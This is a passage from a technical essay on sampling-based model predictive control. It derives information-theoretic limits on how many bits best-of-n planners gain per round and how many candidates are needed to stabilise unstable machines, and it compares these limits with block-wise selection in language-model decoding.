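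The best horizon also depends on how the planner searches. Inoue, Huang and Kalise (2026), in *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control*, compared ordinary MPPI with two planners that sample around many plans at once. In multi-start MPPI the plans improve independently, while in CBO-MPPI they all move towards a weighted average that favours the better ones. The number of rollouts stayed fixed for each task. These horizons gave the lowest median cost over 20 runs:

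| Task | MPPI | Multi-start MPPI | CBO-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point mass around obstacles | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 160 | 20 | 80 |
| Reaching with a three-link arm | 10 | 5 | 5 |

On the pendulum, lengthening the horizon from 80 steps to 320 raised the cost by 44% for MPPI, 59% for multi-start MPPI and 73% for CBO-MPPI. But a horizon of ten steps was too short for CBO-MPPI, which failed in all 20 runs, while multi-start MPPI succeeded in 15. Inoue and colleagues kept the number of rollouts fixed but not the computing time, so the longer horizons also used more model evaluations.

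A long horizon also allows a learned model's prediction errors to build up. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner using the cross-entropy method did best with horizons of 6 to 14 steps on four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's standard setting, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The experiment can't show how much of the drop in returns came from the larger search and how much came from using predictions further ahead.

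### What a warm start carries over

The planner that gained 7.7 points from 250 plans was wasteful because it started afresh at every step. Most controllers keep the rest of the plan. Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, observe that two consecutive planning problems share all their actions except the first and the last. After executing the first action, the controller can move the others forward one place and add a new one at the end:

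(u₁, u₂, …, u_H) → (u₂, …, u_H, new last action)

Inoue and colleagues fill the last place with a zero, while *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions* (2026) repeats the previous last action. The latter also keeps several of the best plans from the round before and shifts each in the same way.

An action therefore enters at the far end of the plan and moves one place closer to execution with every round. If the controller plans once per step, the action goes through up to H rounds of selection before it is executed. In the additive example, only 0.07 of a round's 2.02 bits apply to the action about to be executed. With a warm start, the stored plan keeps the selection applied to later actions.

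Suppose an action's payoff equals its motor setting, with no upper limit. The first plan is all zeros, every new last action starts at zero, and each round draws ten variations of the stored plan with a standard deviation of 1 in each setting. Every round then raises all 25 actions by 0.31 on average. The first action executed has been through one round, the second through two, and so on up to 25. These 25 actions earn a total of 0.31 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) ≈ 100 points, compared with 7.7 for planning afresh. From then on, each round adds 7.7 points to the plan and each executed action removes 7.7, so all of the selection reaches the actions carried out.

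However, the selection is still spread across all the plan's actions. With the same 250 model evaluations per step, a one-step planner could improve its single action through 25 successive batches of ten and gain 38 points per step instead of 7.7. The factor of five from the first comparison remains because a warm start prevents waste but doesn't concentrate the selection on fewer actions. Real motors have limits, so neither planner could keep gaining at these rates.

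The stored selection helps only while the plan still fits the situation. If something unexpected makes the stored plan worthless every five steps, the planner starts again from zeros each time. An action then goes through three rounds on average before execution, and the total over 25 steps drops from 100 points to 23. That is less than the 38 points from planning one action at a time with nothing carried over.

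A plan also loses value if the controller doesn't plan at every step. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) studies a system that lets a fast learned policy act alone and calls the planner only when the situation looks unfamiliar. If K steps have passed since the last plan, shifting that H-action plan forward keeps only its final H − K actions. Once K reaches H − 1, the system discards the old plan.

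Howell and colleagues argue that, because the target keeps moving, it is usually better to measure the state again after one round of improvement than to keep refining the answer to an outdated problem. They compare the task to surfing, because the planner only has to stay near a good solution as that solution moves.

Staying near the previous plan can fail if each round changes the plan too little. Ito, Honda and Wasa (2026), in *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, treat the stored plan as the controller's memory. They show that, for linear systems with quadratic costs and unlimited samples, MPPI moves the stored plan part of the way towards the best plan for the current state. How far it moves depends on the width of the sampling noise relative to the temperature. With narrow noise, MPPI almost repeats its old plan and can fail to stabilize a system that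 is unstable on its own, such as an inverted pendulum. The many earlier rounds behind an action don't help against a new shove, because they ran before it.

Wider noise makes the response faster but leaves fewer useful samples, and a long horizon makes this trade-off much worse. For one motor and a 25-step horizon, if MPPI moves a fraction κ of the way in every direction, Ito and colleagues' upper bound on the share of effective samples is (1 − κ²)^(25/2). This is 88% when κ is 0.1 and about one in a billion when κ is 0.9. To address this, they calculate the part of the plan needed for stability, which can be just the first few actions, and use sampling only for the rest.

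## Do the bits add up when the controller re-plans at every step?

The sample count limits how many bits each round can contribute, and these limits add up across rounds. A planner that chooses among n candidates T times can make any event at most nᵀ times as likely as it would be under random choices, a limit of T log₂ n bits. This holds even if each round starts from the plan kept in the last one. The planner may gain fewer bits than the limit allows. Fifty choices among ten candidates can be worth 135 bits towards a goal or none at all, depending on what information the scores provide along the way.

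### The ceiling for a whole run

To derive the bound, compare the planner with the reference planner, which draws its candidates in the same way but picks one at random. Imagine a complete record of a run: the candidates in each round, which one the planner picked, and how the machine then moved. The probability of a record is a product with three factors for each round:

Pr(candidates, given the past) × Pr(pick, given the candidates and the past) × Pr(movement, given the pick and the past)

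The first factor is the same for both planners, because after the same past they draw from the same proposal distribution. The third is the same because the machine responds to a plan in the same way whichever planner chose it. Only the second factor differs. The real planner picks the best candidate with probability 1, and the reference planner picks it with probability 1/n. Each round can therefore raise the ratio of the two products by a factor of n at most, and T rounds can raise it by nᵀ at most. Adding up all the records in which some event A happens gives

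P(A) ≤ nᵀ R(A)

where P is the probability under the real planner and R the probability under the reference planner.

Suppose a drone steered by random choices flies through a narrow window once in a million runs. A planner that chooses among ten candidates three times per run can get it through at most once in a thousand runs, however good the scores are. To get it through every time, the planner needs at least six choices among ten candidates, or twenty choices between two.

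A warm start doesn't affect the argument, because the stored plan is part of the past and the proof only compares what the two planners would do after the *same* past. In practice their stored plans soon differ, but that results from earlier picks, which the bound has already counted. Gusts of wind and sensor noise belong to the third factor and cancel too. The bound does not cover MPPI, because a weighted average of the candidates is usually a plan that the reference planner could never have picked.

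*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that processing can't increase the largest ratio between two distributions, just as it can't increase the KL divergence. The bound of T log₂ n bits therefore applies to anything we calculate from a run, such as the machine's path or the number of seconds a humanoid stays upright. The paper also proves that Rényi divergences of every order add exactly over independent steps. Rounds of re-planning are not independent, so the bound needs the longer argument above.

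### The average over a run

The rule that split a plan's divergence between its first action and the rest is called the *chain rule*. Applied to rounds, it gives an exact sum even when they depend on one another:

D(whole run) = average D(round 1) + average D(round 2, given the past) + … + average D(round T, given the past)

The averages are over the histories that the real planner produces, so to work out a term, we can stop the real planner at some point and compare its next choice with a random pick from the same candidates. We don't have to simulate the reference planner from the beginning, which for a humanoid would mostly mean simulating a robot that has fallen over.

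If all n candidates in a round are independent draws from one proposal distribution, each term is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Beirami and colleagues prove the corresponding result for language models that write an answer in blocks, choosing the best of n candidates for each block. The divergence of the whole answer is at most that formula times the expected number of blocks. A planner that draws ten fresh candidates per round is therefore limited to 202 bits over a hundred rounds, while the count ceiling is 332 bits.

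The other 130 bits are in the losing candidates. If there are no ties, every complete record that the real planner can produce is exactly nᵀ times as likely under it as under the reference planner, so the divergence between the records equals the ceiling. If the record includes only the sequence of kept plans and the machine's movements, the divergence is at most 202 bits. Keeping only the executed actions can reduce it much further, since selecting among whole plans may only slightly change the distribution of their first actions.

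Predictive Sampling can exceed 202 bits because one of its ten candidates is always the old plan. A round that the old plan is certain to win counts for the full 3.32 bits, so a hundred such rounds reach 332 bits without ever improving the plan. This count is partly reasonable, because random choices would have lost a good plan that the planner kept. But the total would be the same if the old plan were bad and all its variations were worse.

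### A lock with fifty digits

Repeated choices can achieve far more than a single choice with the same number of candidates. For example, a random guess has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of opening a lock with a 50-digit decimal code. Opening it for certain would take 166 bits, or 50 × log₂ 10.

Suppose first that the lock clicks whenever a digit is right. For each of the code's 50 positions, the planner draws ten digits at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps one that clicks if any do. This raises the chance of getting a digit right from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, a factor of 6.5. The whole code becomes 6.5⁵⁰ times as likely to be right, which is about 135 bits of optimization from 500 guesses.

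Because of the missing 31 bits, the lock opens only about once in two billion attempts. The planner falls short because ten random digits usually include repeats. If the ten candidates were all different, it would open the lock every time and reach the ceiling of 166 bits. It would also open the lock every time if it kept drawing for each digit until it heard a click, which would take 500 guesses on average. With a fixed number of random guesses per digit, it would need 50 for each, or 2,500 in all, to have a 77% chance of opening the lock.

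(These figures count how much likelier the planner makes one event, opening the lock. The KL divergence over all the codes it enters is lower, at 64 bits, because it averages in the many codes with some digits wrong.)

Now suppose the lock gives no clicks, so the planner can only test complete codes. Testing 500 random codes makes success 500 times as likely as testing one, a gain of about 9 bits. In an intermediate case, the lock clicks only when a whole group of digits is right. The table shows what 500 guesses achieve for different group sizes.

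| Digits confirmed together | Number of choices | Guesses per choice | Count ceiling (bits) | Bits towards opening the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 166 | 135 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 108 | 105 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 33 | 33 |
| 50 | 1 | 500 | 9 | 9 |

Each additional choice multiplies the odds, while more guesses within one choice only add to them. This is also why redrawing the humanoid's 63 numbers one at a time took 126 draws in the earlier example instead of 2⁶³.

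But more choices don't help without scores to guide them. Suppose the planner still picks one of ten digits for each position but gets no feedback until it has entered the whole code. All ten candidates then tie at every position, so it picks at random. Its fifty choices have a ceiling of 166 bits but add nothing to its chance of success.

The bits also don't add up when the scores repeat the same information. If each of fifty rounds scored whole codes only on their first digit, the planner would soon get that digit right and gain 3.3 bits, and the later rounds would add nothing. Bits towards a goal add up when each step's score carries separate information about the goal.

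A controller's successive scores overlap heavily because consecutive plans cover nearly the same future steps. Once the stored plan is close to the best one for the current state, further rounds improve it little until the robot moves, something pushes it, or the plan extends to new future steps.

### Choosing block by block

A program can use a language model to make one large choice, by selecting among complete answers, or many small ones, by building an answer from selected pieces, so the two can be compared directly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which a sequence has m independent symbols, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the sequence's reward is their average. Nearly all long random sequences have an average close to the mean, μ. By a standard inequality, the chance that a sequence's average exceeds μ by ε or more is at most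 exp(−2mε²), so the number of candidates a planner needs to find one by selecting whole sequences grows exponentially with m.

If each symbol's reward is either 0 or 1, choosing the best of n candidates separately for every symbol raises the average reward from μ to 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, whatever the sequence length. When μ = 0.5, two candidates per symbol are enough to reach an average of 0.75. Reaching the same average by selecting whole sequences takes at least about 500 candidates for 50 symbols and 270,000 for 100.

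Both methods apply about the same amount of selection. Choosing between two candidates for each of 50 symbols produces a KL divergence of 0.19 bits per symbol, or 9.4 in total, and choosing once among 500 sequences produces at most 9 bits. But the first method generates 100 symbols, while the second generates 25,000. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that in this additive setting the ideal weighted distribution is the same whether one applies the weights to symbols or to whole sequences. The methods differ only when a program has to approximate that distribution by drawing samples.

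In real sequences, earlier steps affect later ones, and the benefit of a good early move may appear only later. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider sequences in which each state depends on the one before and each transition has its own reward. Selecting whole sequences still approaches the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence as the length m grows, but only if the sample count grows as exp(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per step. Even at 0.1 nats per step, that means about 22,000 candidates for 100 steps and 485 million for 200.

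They also show that a program could produce the ideal distribution one step at a time. It would have to weight each possible next state b by

(default probability of b) × exp(β × reward for this step) × h(b)

where β sets how strongly the weights favour reward, and h(b) is the average of exp(β × all later rewards) when the rest of the sequence follows the default. Without h, each step would favour immediate reward and could lead into a dead end. Choosing step by step therefore avoids the exponential sample count only if something supplies h, and for most real tasks nobody can compute it exactly.

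Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a network to estimate something similar. The network takes an unfinished answer and predicts the reward it would receive if the language model completed it in its usual way. The program draws K continuations of M tokens (word fragments), keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and continues from there.

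In the first experiment the reward was the length of the answer, so the true objective was known. Choosing the best of six for each block achieved about the same length and divergence as choosing the best of 50 whole answers. The formula for adding divergences makes this plausible, since three choices among six come to at most 4.15 bits and one choice among 50 to at most 4.23. Users also see the first words sooner, because the program can release each block once it is chosen.

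The results were weaker when quality was harder to predict. For helpful and harmless replies, and for summaries, block-by-block selection beat several training methods but did not match selecting whole answers at the same divergence. On held-out pairs of replies, the scorers for unfinished text matched human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that scored complete replies. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy training data is the cause. Even on the length task, one of their two scorers performed poorly block by block, and its predictions were visibly noisier than the other's.

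Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and divergence, the opposite of what the lock suggests. The lock's clicks are always right, whereas a learned scorer can only estimate how a short fragment will turn out. The accounting may also explain part of the effect. Mudgal and colleagues used the upper bound to calculate the divergence of block-by-block selection, counting the full amount for every block. Short candidate blocks are more likely to be identical, which makes the true divergence lower than the formula gives.

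A controller also chooses many times. Unlike these programs, it can revise the later part of a plan in the next round and measure the effect of its last action, but it carries out only a small part of each plan it selects.

### Divergence from where?

The totals so far compare the planner with a reference planner whose stored plan also changes from round to round. A different reference can give a very different total.

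Suppose a plan consists of a single number that starts at zero, and each round of planning adds a random step with mean 1 and variance 1. After ten rounds, the number follows a bell curve with mean 10 and variance 10. A reference that drifts at random adds steps with mean 0 and variance 1, so it ends with mean 0 and variance 10. For two bell curves with means m apart, where v is the variance of the first and s² that of the second, the divergence in nats is

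D = (m²/s² + v/s² − 1 − ln(v/s²))/2

The KL divergence from the drifting reference is 100/20 = 5 nats, or half a nat per round. The divergence from the original proposal, which has mean 0 and variance 1, is (100 + 10 − 1 − ln 10)/2 ≈ 53 nats.

The gap between the two counts widens with time. After T rounds, the same run has a divergence of T/2 nats from the drifting reference and about T²/2 nats from the original proposal. At 100 rounds, those are 50 nats and about 5,000 nats.

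With actual best-of-ten selection, the divergence from the original proposal can exceed the count ceiling. If each round draws ten variations of the number with a standard deviation of 1 and keeps the highest, the steps average 1.54, and ten rounds move the plan to about 15.4. That is 172 bits from the original proposal, while the ceiling for ten choices among ten candidates is 33 bits. The ceiling limits how far selection can move the planner from a *reference planner* whose proposals also move. Measured over the plans it keeps, the best-of-ten planner is 20 bits from that reference.

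The larger number is still useful because it indicates how hard the same result would be to reach without a warm start. A draw from the original proposal lands above 10 about once in 10²³ times, while ten rounds of ten candidates get well past 10 with a hundred draws. The 20 bits measure the selection the planner applied, and the 172 bits reflect how far it got by moving its proposals as it went.

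The same issue affects the training of language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized models against a learned reward and tracked the result with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. In best-of-n, divergence from the initial model grows roughly as log n, because every candidate comes from that model. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the last update produced. There the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, as in the example above.

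Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given improvement, and more before the true objective began to suffer. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. They point out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting the score, while a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by the learned reward they reached.

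Divergence from a fixed reference is still the usual measure of effort. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it in a formula that predicts performance from the amount of optimization and the amount of data used to learn the reward. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments and held for both best-of-n and direct reweighting of the original distribution. Both methods change a fixed distribution once, which may be why the same measure works for both. A warm-started planner changes its proposals repeatedly, so in this respect it is closer to reinforcement learning.

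### Bits per second

Adding the ceilings for all the rounds in a second gives a rate in bits per second. In the published examples for Predictive Sampling, one round takes between 1 and 20 milliseconds, so the planner completes between 50 and 1,000 rounds a second. With ten candidates per round, the ceiling is between 166 and 3,322 bits per second.

This rate doesn't measure the planner's skill. A faster processor raises it even if the extra rounds compare nearly identical plans for a robot that has hardly moved. A shorter horizon also raises it, because shorter simulations finish sooner, but the planner then misses whatever happens later. A planner with a sign error in its cost function has the same rate as one with the correct cost function.

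The rate does help in deciding how to divide computing time. Suppose a computer can simulate 1,000 candidates a second, and we must choose only how many to compare in each round. The last column assumes that costs follow a bell curve with a constant spread and that a warm start preserves every improvement.

| Candidates per round | Rounds per second | Count ceiling (bits per second) | Maximum KL divergence (bits per second) | Total gain per second (standard deviations) |
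|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 528 | 208 | 282 |
| 10 | 100 | 332 | 202 | 154 |
| 100 | 10 | 66 | 52 | 25 |
| 1000 | 1 | 10 | 8.5 | 3.2 |

Many small rounds do better on every measure, for the same reason as with the lock. The ceiling per simulation, (log₂ n)/n bits, is highest at n = 3. But the assumptions favour small rounds. A processor with many cores can simulate ten candidates in about the time it takes to simulate one, so rounds of three would leave most of it idle. Each round also has fixed overhead, such as measuring the state. And gains can't keep adding at a constant rate once the plan is nearly optimal.

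Howell and colleagues' experience with a four-legged robot suggests that the planning rate matters in practice. On slower computers, the robot often struggled to climb the steep slope. Slowing the simulation gave the planner more time per simulated second, and it could then plan a successful climb. Running the simulation at half speed doubles the number of planning rounds per simulated second, and so doubles the ceiling, without changing the algorithm. Howell and colleagues report no success rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

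Howell and colleagues see the high planning rate as one reason, but probably not the only one, why such a simple method can compete with planners that return better solutions less often. Staying near a good plan as it moves, which they compared to surfing, is easier than converging on the best plan. They argue that simple algorithms do better when judged on this than on how closely they converge.

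## How many candidates per step does feedback control need?

A best-of-n planner that measures its machine at every step responds to each measurement by choosing among n candidates. If the candidates don't depend on that measurement, the choice carries at most log₂ n bits of information about it. Controlling a machine that drifts away from its target when left alone, such as a standing humanoid robot, requires a minimum amount of this information at every step, so the planner needs a minimum number of candidates. That minimum is often only two or three, but working planners usually need many more.

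### What observation adds

In 2004, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much a controller can gain by observing the state before it acts. They measured success by the drop in *entropy*, which is the average of −log₂ p over the possible states and is low when the state is predictable. Let X be the state before the action A, and Y the state after it. A *blind* policy chooses A without any information about X. Earplugs work blindly, for instance, while noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and play an opposite wave. The *mutual information* I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X given A) is the number of bits by which knowing the action would reduce our uncertainty about the state. For a blind policy it is zero. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem is

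H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

where ΔH_blind is the largest drop in entropy that any blind policy achieves from any starting distribution.

Consider a guessing game. A computer picks a string of five bits at random, and a player enters another string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A player who sees nothing can do no better than enter a fixed string other than 00000, such as 11111. This lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94, because the computer now outputs 00000 whether it picked 00000 or 11111. A player who sees the first few bits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones:

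| Bits seen | Entropy of the output | Drop in entropy | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The limit starts at 1 instead of 0.06 because ΔH_blind allows for any starting distribution. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player who entered 11111 would remove one bit of uncertainty.

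The theorem limits the total drop in entropy, not how much each observed bit contributes to it. The fifth bit alone lowers the entropy by 2.83 bits, because the player can match every string only after seeing all five bits. Observed bits can also be useless. A player who sees all five and enters the opposite of each has five bits of mutual information but never gets a match, so the entropy stays at 5.

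The proof is short. Take all the cases in which the policy chooses one particular action a. Within those cases the action is fixed, so the policy is blind, and the entropy drops by at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over actions gives

H(Y given A) ≥ H(X given A) − ΔH_blind

The left-hand side is at most H(Y), and H(X given A) equals H(X) − I(X; A). Substituting these and rearranging gives the theorem.

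### At most log₂ n bits about the state

Predictive Sampling draws its candidates around the stored plan, and the newly measured state only comes in afterwards, when the program simulates them. Someone who knew the stored plan and saw the list of candidates without their scores would therefore learn nothing new about the state. The only new information is which candidate the planner picks, and a pick among n has an entropy of at most log₂ n. Write M for the stored plan, C for the list of candidates and K for the position of the chosen one, with a vertical bar meaning "given". Then

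I(X; A | M) ≤ I(X; C | M) + I(X; K | C, M) ≤ 0 + log₂ n

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem then implies that the latest measurement can add at most log₂ n bits to the drop in entropy in one round, or 3.32 bits for the humanoid's ten candidates. The action may carry more information than this about the state in total, because the stored plan also reflects earlier measurements.

Most planners will fall well short of the theorem's limit. In the string game, a planner that drew ten random strings and entered the matching one, if there was one, would lower the entropy by about 0.63 bits, compared with a limit of 4.32 bits.

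### How much can one observed bit unlock?

John Wentworth asked a related question about whether a system that observes N more bits can perform at most N more bits of optimization. The system receives a random goal, and the amount of optimization is the number of bits the outcome reveals about that goal. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the system's action, a single bit, equals a hidden coin flip, and 1 if it doesn't. Without seeing the coin, the system gets a random outcome whatever it does, which is zero bits of optimization. If it sees the coin, it can produce either outcome, so observing one bit has added one bit of optimization.

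The conjecture is nevertheless false. Suppose a device passes on a million-bit message only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs 0. A sender who has observed the password gets all million bits through, while one who has to guess it succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. Observing those 50 bits therefore multiplies the sender's influence by 2⁵⁰, whereas under the conjecture it could add at most 50 bits.

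A best-of-n planner would gain much less from seeing the password. If it draws passwords blindly, n candidates raise the chance of a correct one by a factor of at most n, so it would need around 2⁵⁰ candidates to get in reliably. Even if every candidate contained the right password, the planner would be choosing among n ready-made messages, and that choice conveys at most log₂ n bits about its goal. To use the whole channel, it would have to use both the password and the goal when composing its candidates.

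Predictability is also a poor measure of success. The password device almost always outputs 0 when a blind sender uses it, so its output has almost no entropy. A 2026 extension of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem therefore replaces entropy with a loss, the KL divergence between a goal distribution and the outcomes a policy produces. If a policy has a lower loss than the best policy without access to the state, its mutual information with the state must be at least the difference between the two losses, minus a correction term. The correction is zero for a policy with zero loss, so its mutual information must be at least the loss of the best uninformed policy.

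For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, and a person has to go out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. The best uninformed policy is to toss a coin, which has a loss of one bit, so someone who always gets it right must have at least one bit of information about the weather. The original theorem can't establish this, because a person who stays at home every day always fails, which is a perfectly predictable outcome. The extension's baseline is also easier to compute, at least when some action can produce every outcome the goal calls for. A simple iteration that starts from choosing actions at random converges to the best uninformed policy.

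A planner choosing between "umbrella" and "no umbrella" needs at least two candidates to be right every day, since choosing from one candidate carries no information. But random draws can repeat, as with the lock's digits, so a planner that draws two candidates at random is right on only 75% of days, and one that draws ten is right on 99.9%.

### The minimum for an unstable machine

The number of candidates needed is easiest to calculate for systems that drift away from their targets without control. If a broom balanced on a hand leans by a small angle, and that angle would grow to 1.5 times its size by the next step if the hand stayed still, the broom's *growth factor* is 1.5. A linear system with several dimensions has one growth factor for each (the magnitudes of the eigenvalues of its matrix), and it is unstable if any of them exceeds 1.

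If the deviation can lie anywhere in an interval of length L, one step of growth by a factor a stretches that interval to aL. With n possible actions, the controller can at best divide the stretched interval into n equal pieces and move each piece back to the centre, leaving an interval of length aL/n. The interval therefore grows unless n is at least a. In several dimensions, the same argument applies to volumes, and n must be at least the product of the growth factors above 1.

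The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives the same result. Stretching raises the entropy by log₂ a, and a fixed action shifts the distribution without narrowing it, so entropy rises by log₂ a under even the best blind policy. By the theorem, entropy can hold steady only if I(X; A) is at least log₂ a. A best-of-n planner's choice carries at most log₂ n bits, so n must be at least a.

Control theorists call the general result the *data-rate theorem*. They were interested in controllers that receive measurements over a slow digital link. Stabilizing a linear system takes at least

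log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …

bits per step, where the sum includes every growth factor above 1. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), the first results covered a single dimension, and Tatikonda and Mitter extended them to several dimensions with bounded disturbances. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, then dealt with random disturbances of unlimited size. For growth factors of 2 and 1.5, the minimum is 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits, which means at least three candidates per step.

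Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, give a counting proof that covers a whole run. It adapts easily to planners. Fix the planner's random numbers in advance and ignore the disturbances, which can only make the task harder. The candidates in each round then depend only on earlier choices, so T rounds lead to at most nᵀ different sequences of actions. Each sequence can bring only a narrow range of starting points back to the target, and that range shrinks by a factor of a with every step. The probability of ending up in a target interval of length ℓ is therefore at most

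(n/a)ᵀ × f × ℓ

where f is the highest probability density of the starting point. For example, take a growth factor of 3, two candidates per step, a starting point spread evenly over an interval of length 2 and a target of the same length. The chance of being on target after 20 steps is at most 0.03%, however good the scores are.

Kostina and colleagues also found the exact number of options a controller needs when random disturbances never stop. It is the product of the unstable growth factors, rounded down, plus one. Factors of 2 and 1.5 have a product of 3, so the controller needs four options. Three would only cancel the growth, and the disturbances would build up. If the product were 2.9, three would be enough.

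The theorem also assumes that the starting point has a probability density. Kostina and colleagues give an exception where the starting point lies in the Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. With a growth factor of 2.9 and no disturbances, two options per step are enough, because the controller only needs to know whether the state is in the left or the right remaining third.

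These minimums are very low for real robots. A humanoid with its centre of mass a metre above its ankles falls roughly like an upside-down pendulum of that length, and a small lean grows as about e^(3.1t), with t in seconds. Over a 20-millisecond step, the lean grows by a factor of about 1.06. Control requires 4.5 bits per second for falling forwards or backwards and another 4.5 for falling sideways, or 9 in total. Choosing among ten candidates every 20 milliseconds provides at most 166 bits per second. In principle, with perfectly placed candidates and no disturbances, the robot could stay up with one choice among ten every 0.37 seconds.

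### When the minimum does not apply

The minimum holds only if the candidates are drawn without using the current measurement. If a planner's proposals already include a correction for the measured state, such as a push back in proportion to the lean, plus some noise, it may keep the system upright with a single candidate and no selection, because the information about the state reaches the action through the proposal.

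Pan and colleagues show how much such proposals can help *within* a round. If an unstable linear system follows a fixed sequence of actions, small random changes early in the sequence grow until the simulated path is far off. Pan and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to find one low-cost plan grows roughly as

a^(2H−2) / √H

with the horizon H, even if the proposal distribution is centred on the best plan. With a growth factor of 1.2, lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 25 multiplies the number of samples by about 150. They then let the simulated machine correct itself as it goes, by drawing actions from a noisy feedback rule. The number of samples needed no longer grows with the horizon. For linear systems with quadratic costs, they show that this is equivalent to drawing whole plans from the best possible bell curve, one in which later actions tend to compensate for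 earlier ones.

The number of samples a planner needs grows with the planning horizon, but this is separate from the data-rate theorem's requirement. A plan of 25 actions has to work in simulation without any corrections, so a planner may need thousands of samples to find one that does. The data-rate theorem assumes a new measurement before every choice, so each choice only has to undo one step's growth in error.

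The minimum also doesn't apply to MPPI, and neither does the ceiling of T log₂ n bits for a whole run, because MPPI averages the candidates instead of picking one. A weighted average of two candidate actions, 0 and 1, can be any number between them, and its exact value can carry far more than one bit about the state. Many robots also have fast feedback loops inside their motors that hold each joint at its commanded position, and these loops respond to the state without using any of the planner's bits.

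Sensors can limit control more than the number of candidates does. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves a similar minimum for the rate at which measurements must provide information about the unstable part of the state. If a camera provides less than that, no number of candidates will stabilize the machine.

Even a stable system can need information at every step. *Invariance entropy* measures how quickly the number of action sequences needed to keep a system inside a given region grows with time. Yao (2026), in *Invariance Entropy in the Dust*, constructs a system whose starting state encodes an endless list of plus and minus signs. To stay exactly on target, the controller has to match the next sign in every unit of time, which takes 2ᵀ action sequences for T units, or one bit per unit. The system is still stable, because the effect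 of each action fades exponentially. If we allow any error, however small, only a fixed number of signs at the start matter, and the long-run rate falls to zero bits per unit. The minimum information a planner needs per step can therefore depend on whether the task has to be done exactly or only very nearly.

### Why planners need more than the minimum

The controllers in the data-rate theorem place their options exactly where they are useful, but a planner draws its candidates at random. Suppose a third of the proposal distribution would keep the machine under control at each step. Three well-placed options would always be enough, but ten random candidates would all miss 1.7% of the time, or nearly once a second at 50 steps a second. A single miss may not matter much, since the machine can recover at the next step if the deviation hasn't grown too far.

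The width of the proposals also matters. Nair and Evans showed that if disturbances have no upper limit, a controller with a fixed set of options will eventually face a disturbance too large to correct, no matter how many options it has. Kostina and colleagues' controller handles this by periodically checking whether the state has left the expected range. If it has, the controller repeatedly widens the range by a constant factor until it finds the state, then narrows it again. A planner with a fixed noise width has the same weakness as a controller with fixed options. Ten draws from a bell curve rarely fall more than three standard deviations from the stored plan, but the correction an unstable machine needs grows exponentially.

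*Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* calculates how many samples are sufficient for MPPI to control a linear system. Its example is an object pushed along a line, with random disturbances. Both of the system's growth factors are 1, so the data-rate theorem requires zero bits per step, and by Kostina and colleagues' formula a controller needs only two options. For MPPI, 153 samples are sufficient, or 7.3 bits, with a 5% allowance for bad samples at each step. That figure uses a constant chosen for this example, and the paper says it isn't universal. Lei and colleagues note that existing stability results for MPPI either rely on special problem structures or involve constants that are hard to quantify.

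The paper reports a decay factor for each sample count, measured in simulations without disturbances. Deviations shrink over time if the factor is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

| Sample count | Decay factor |
|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | above 1 |
| 50 | 0.995 |
| 200 | 0.939 |
| 1000 | 0.886 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |
| Exact optimal controller | 0.362 |

So 153 is a realistic estimate of what this planner needs, and two is far too low. Part of the reason is probably that the proposals are narrow. Each run started at position 5 with velocity 5, where the optimal first push is about −10.6. The sampling noise had a standard deviation of 1, so if the stored plan starts at zero, the strongest of 200 sampled pushes will usually be only about 2.8. The planner has to build up the push over several rounds while the object moves away. Each plan also contained ten pushes, and only the first took effect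 before the next round.

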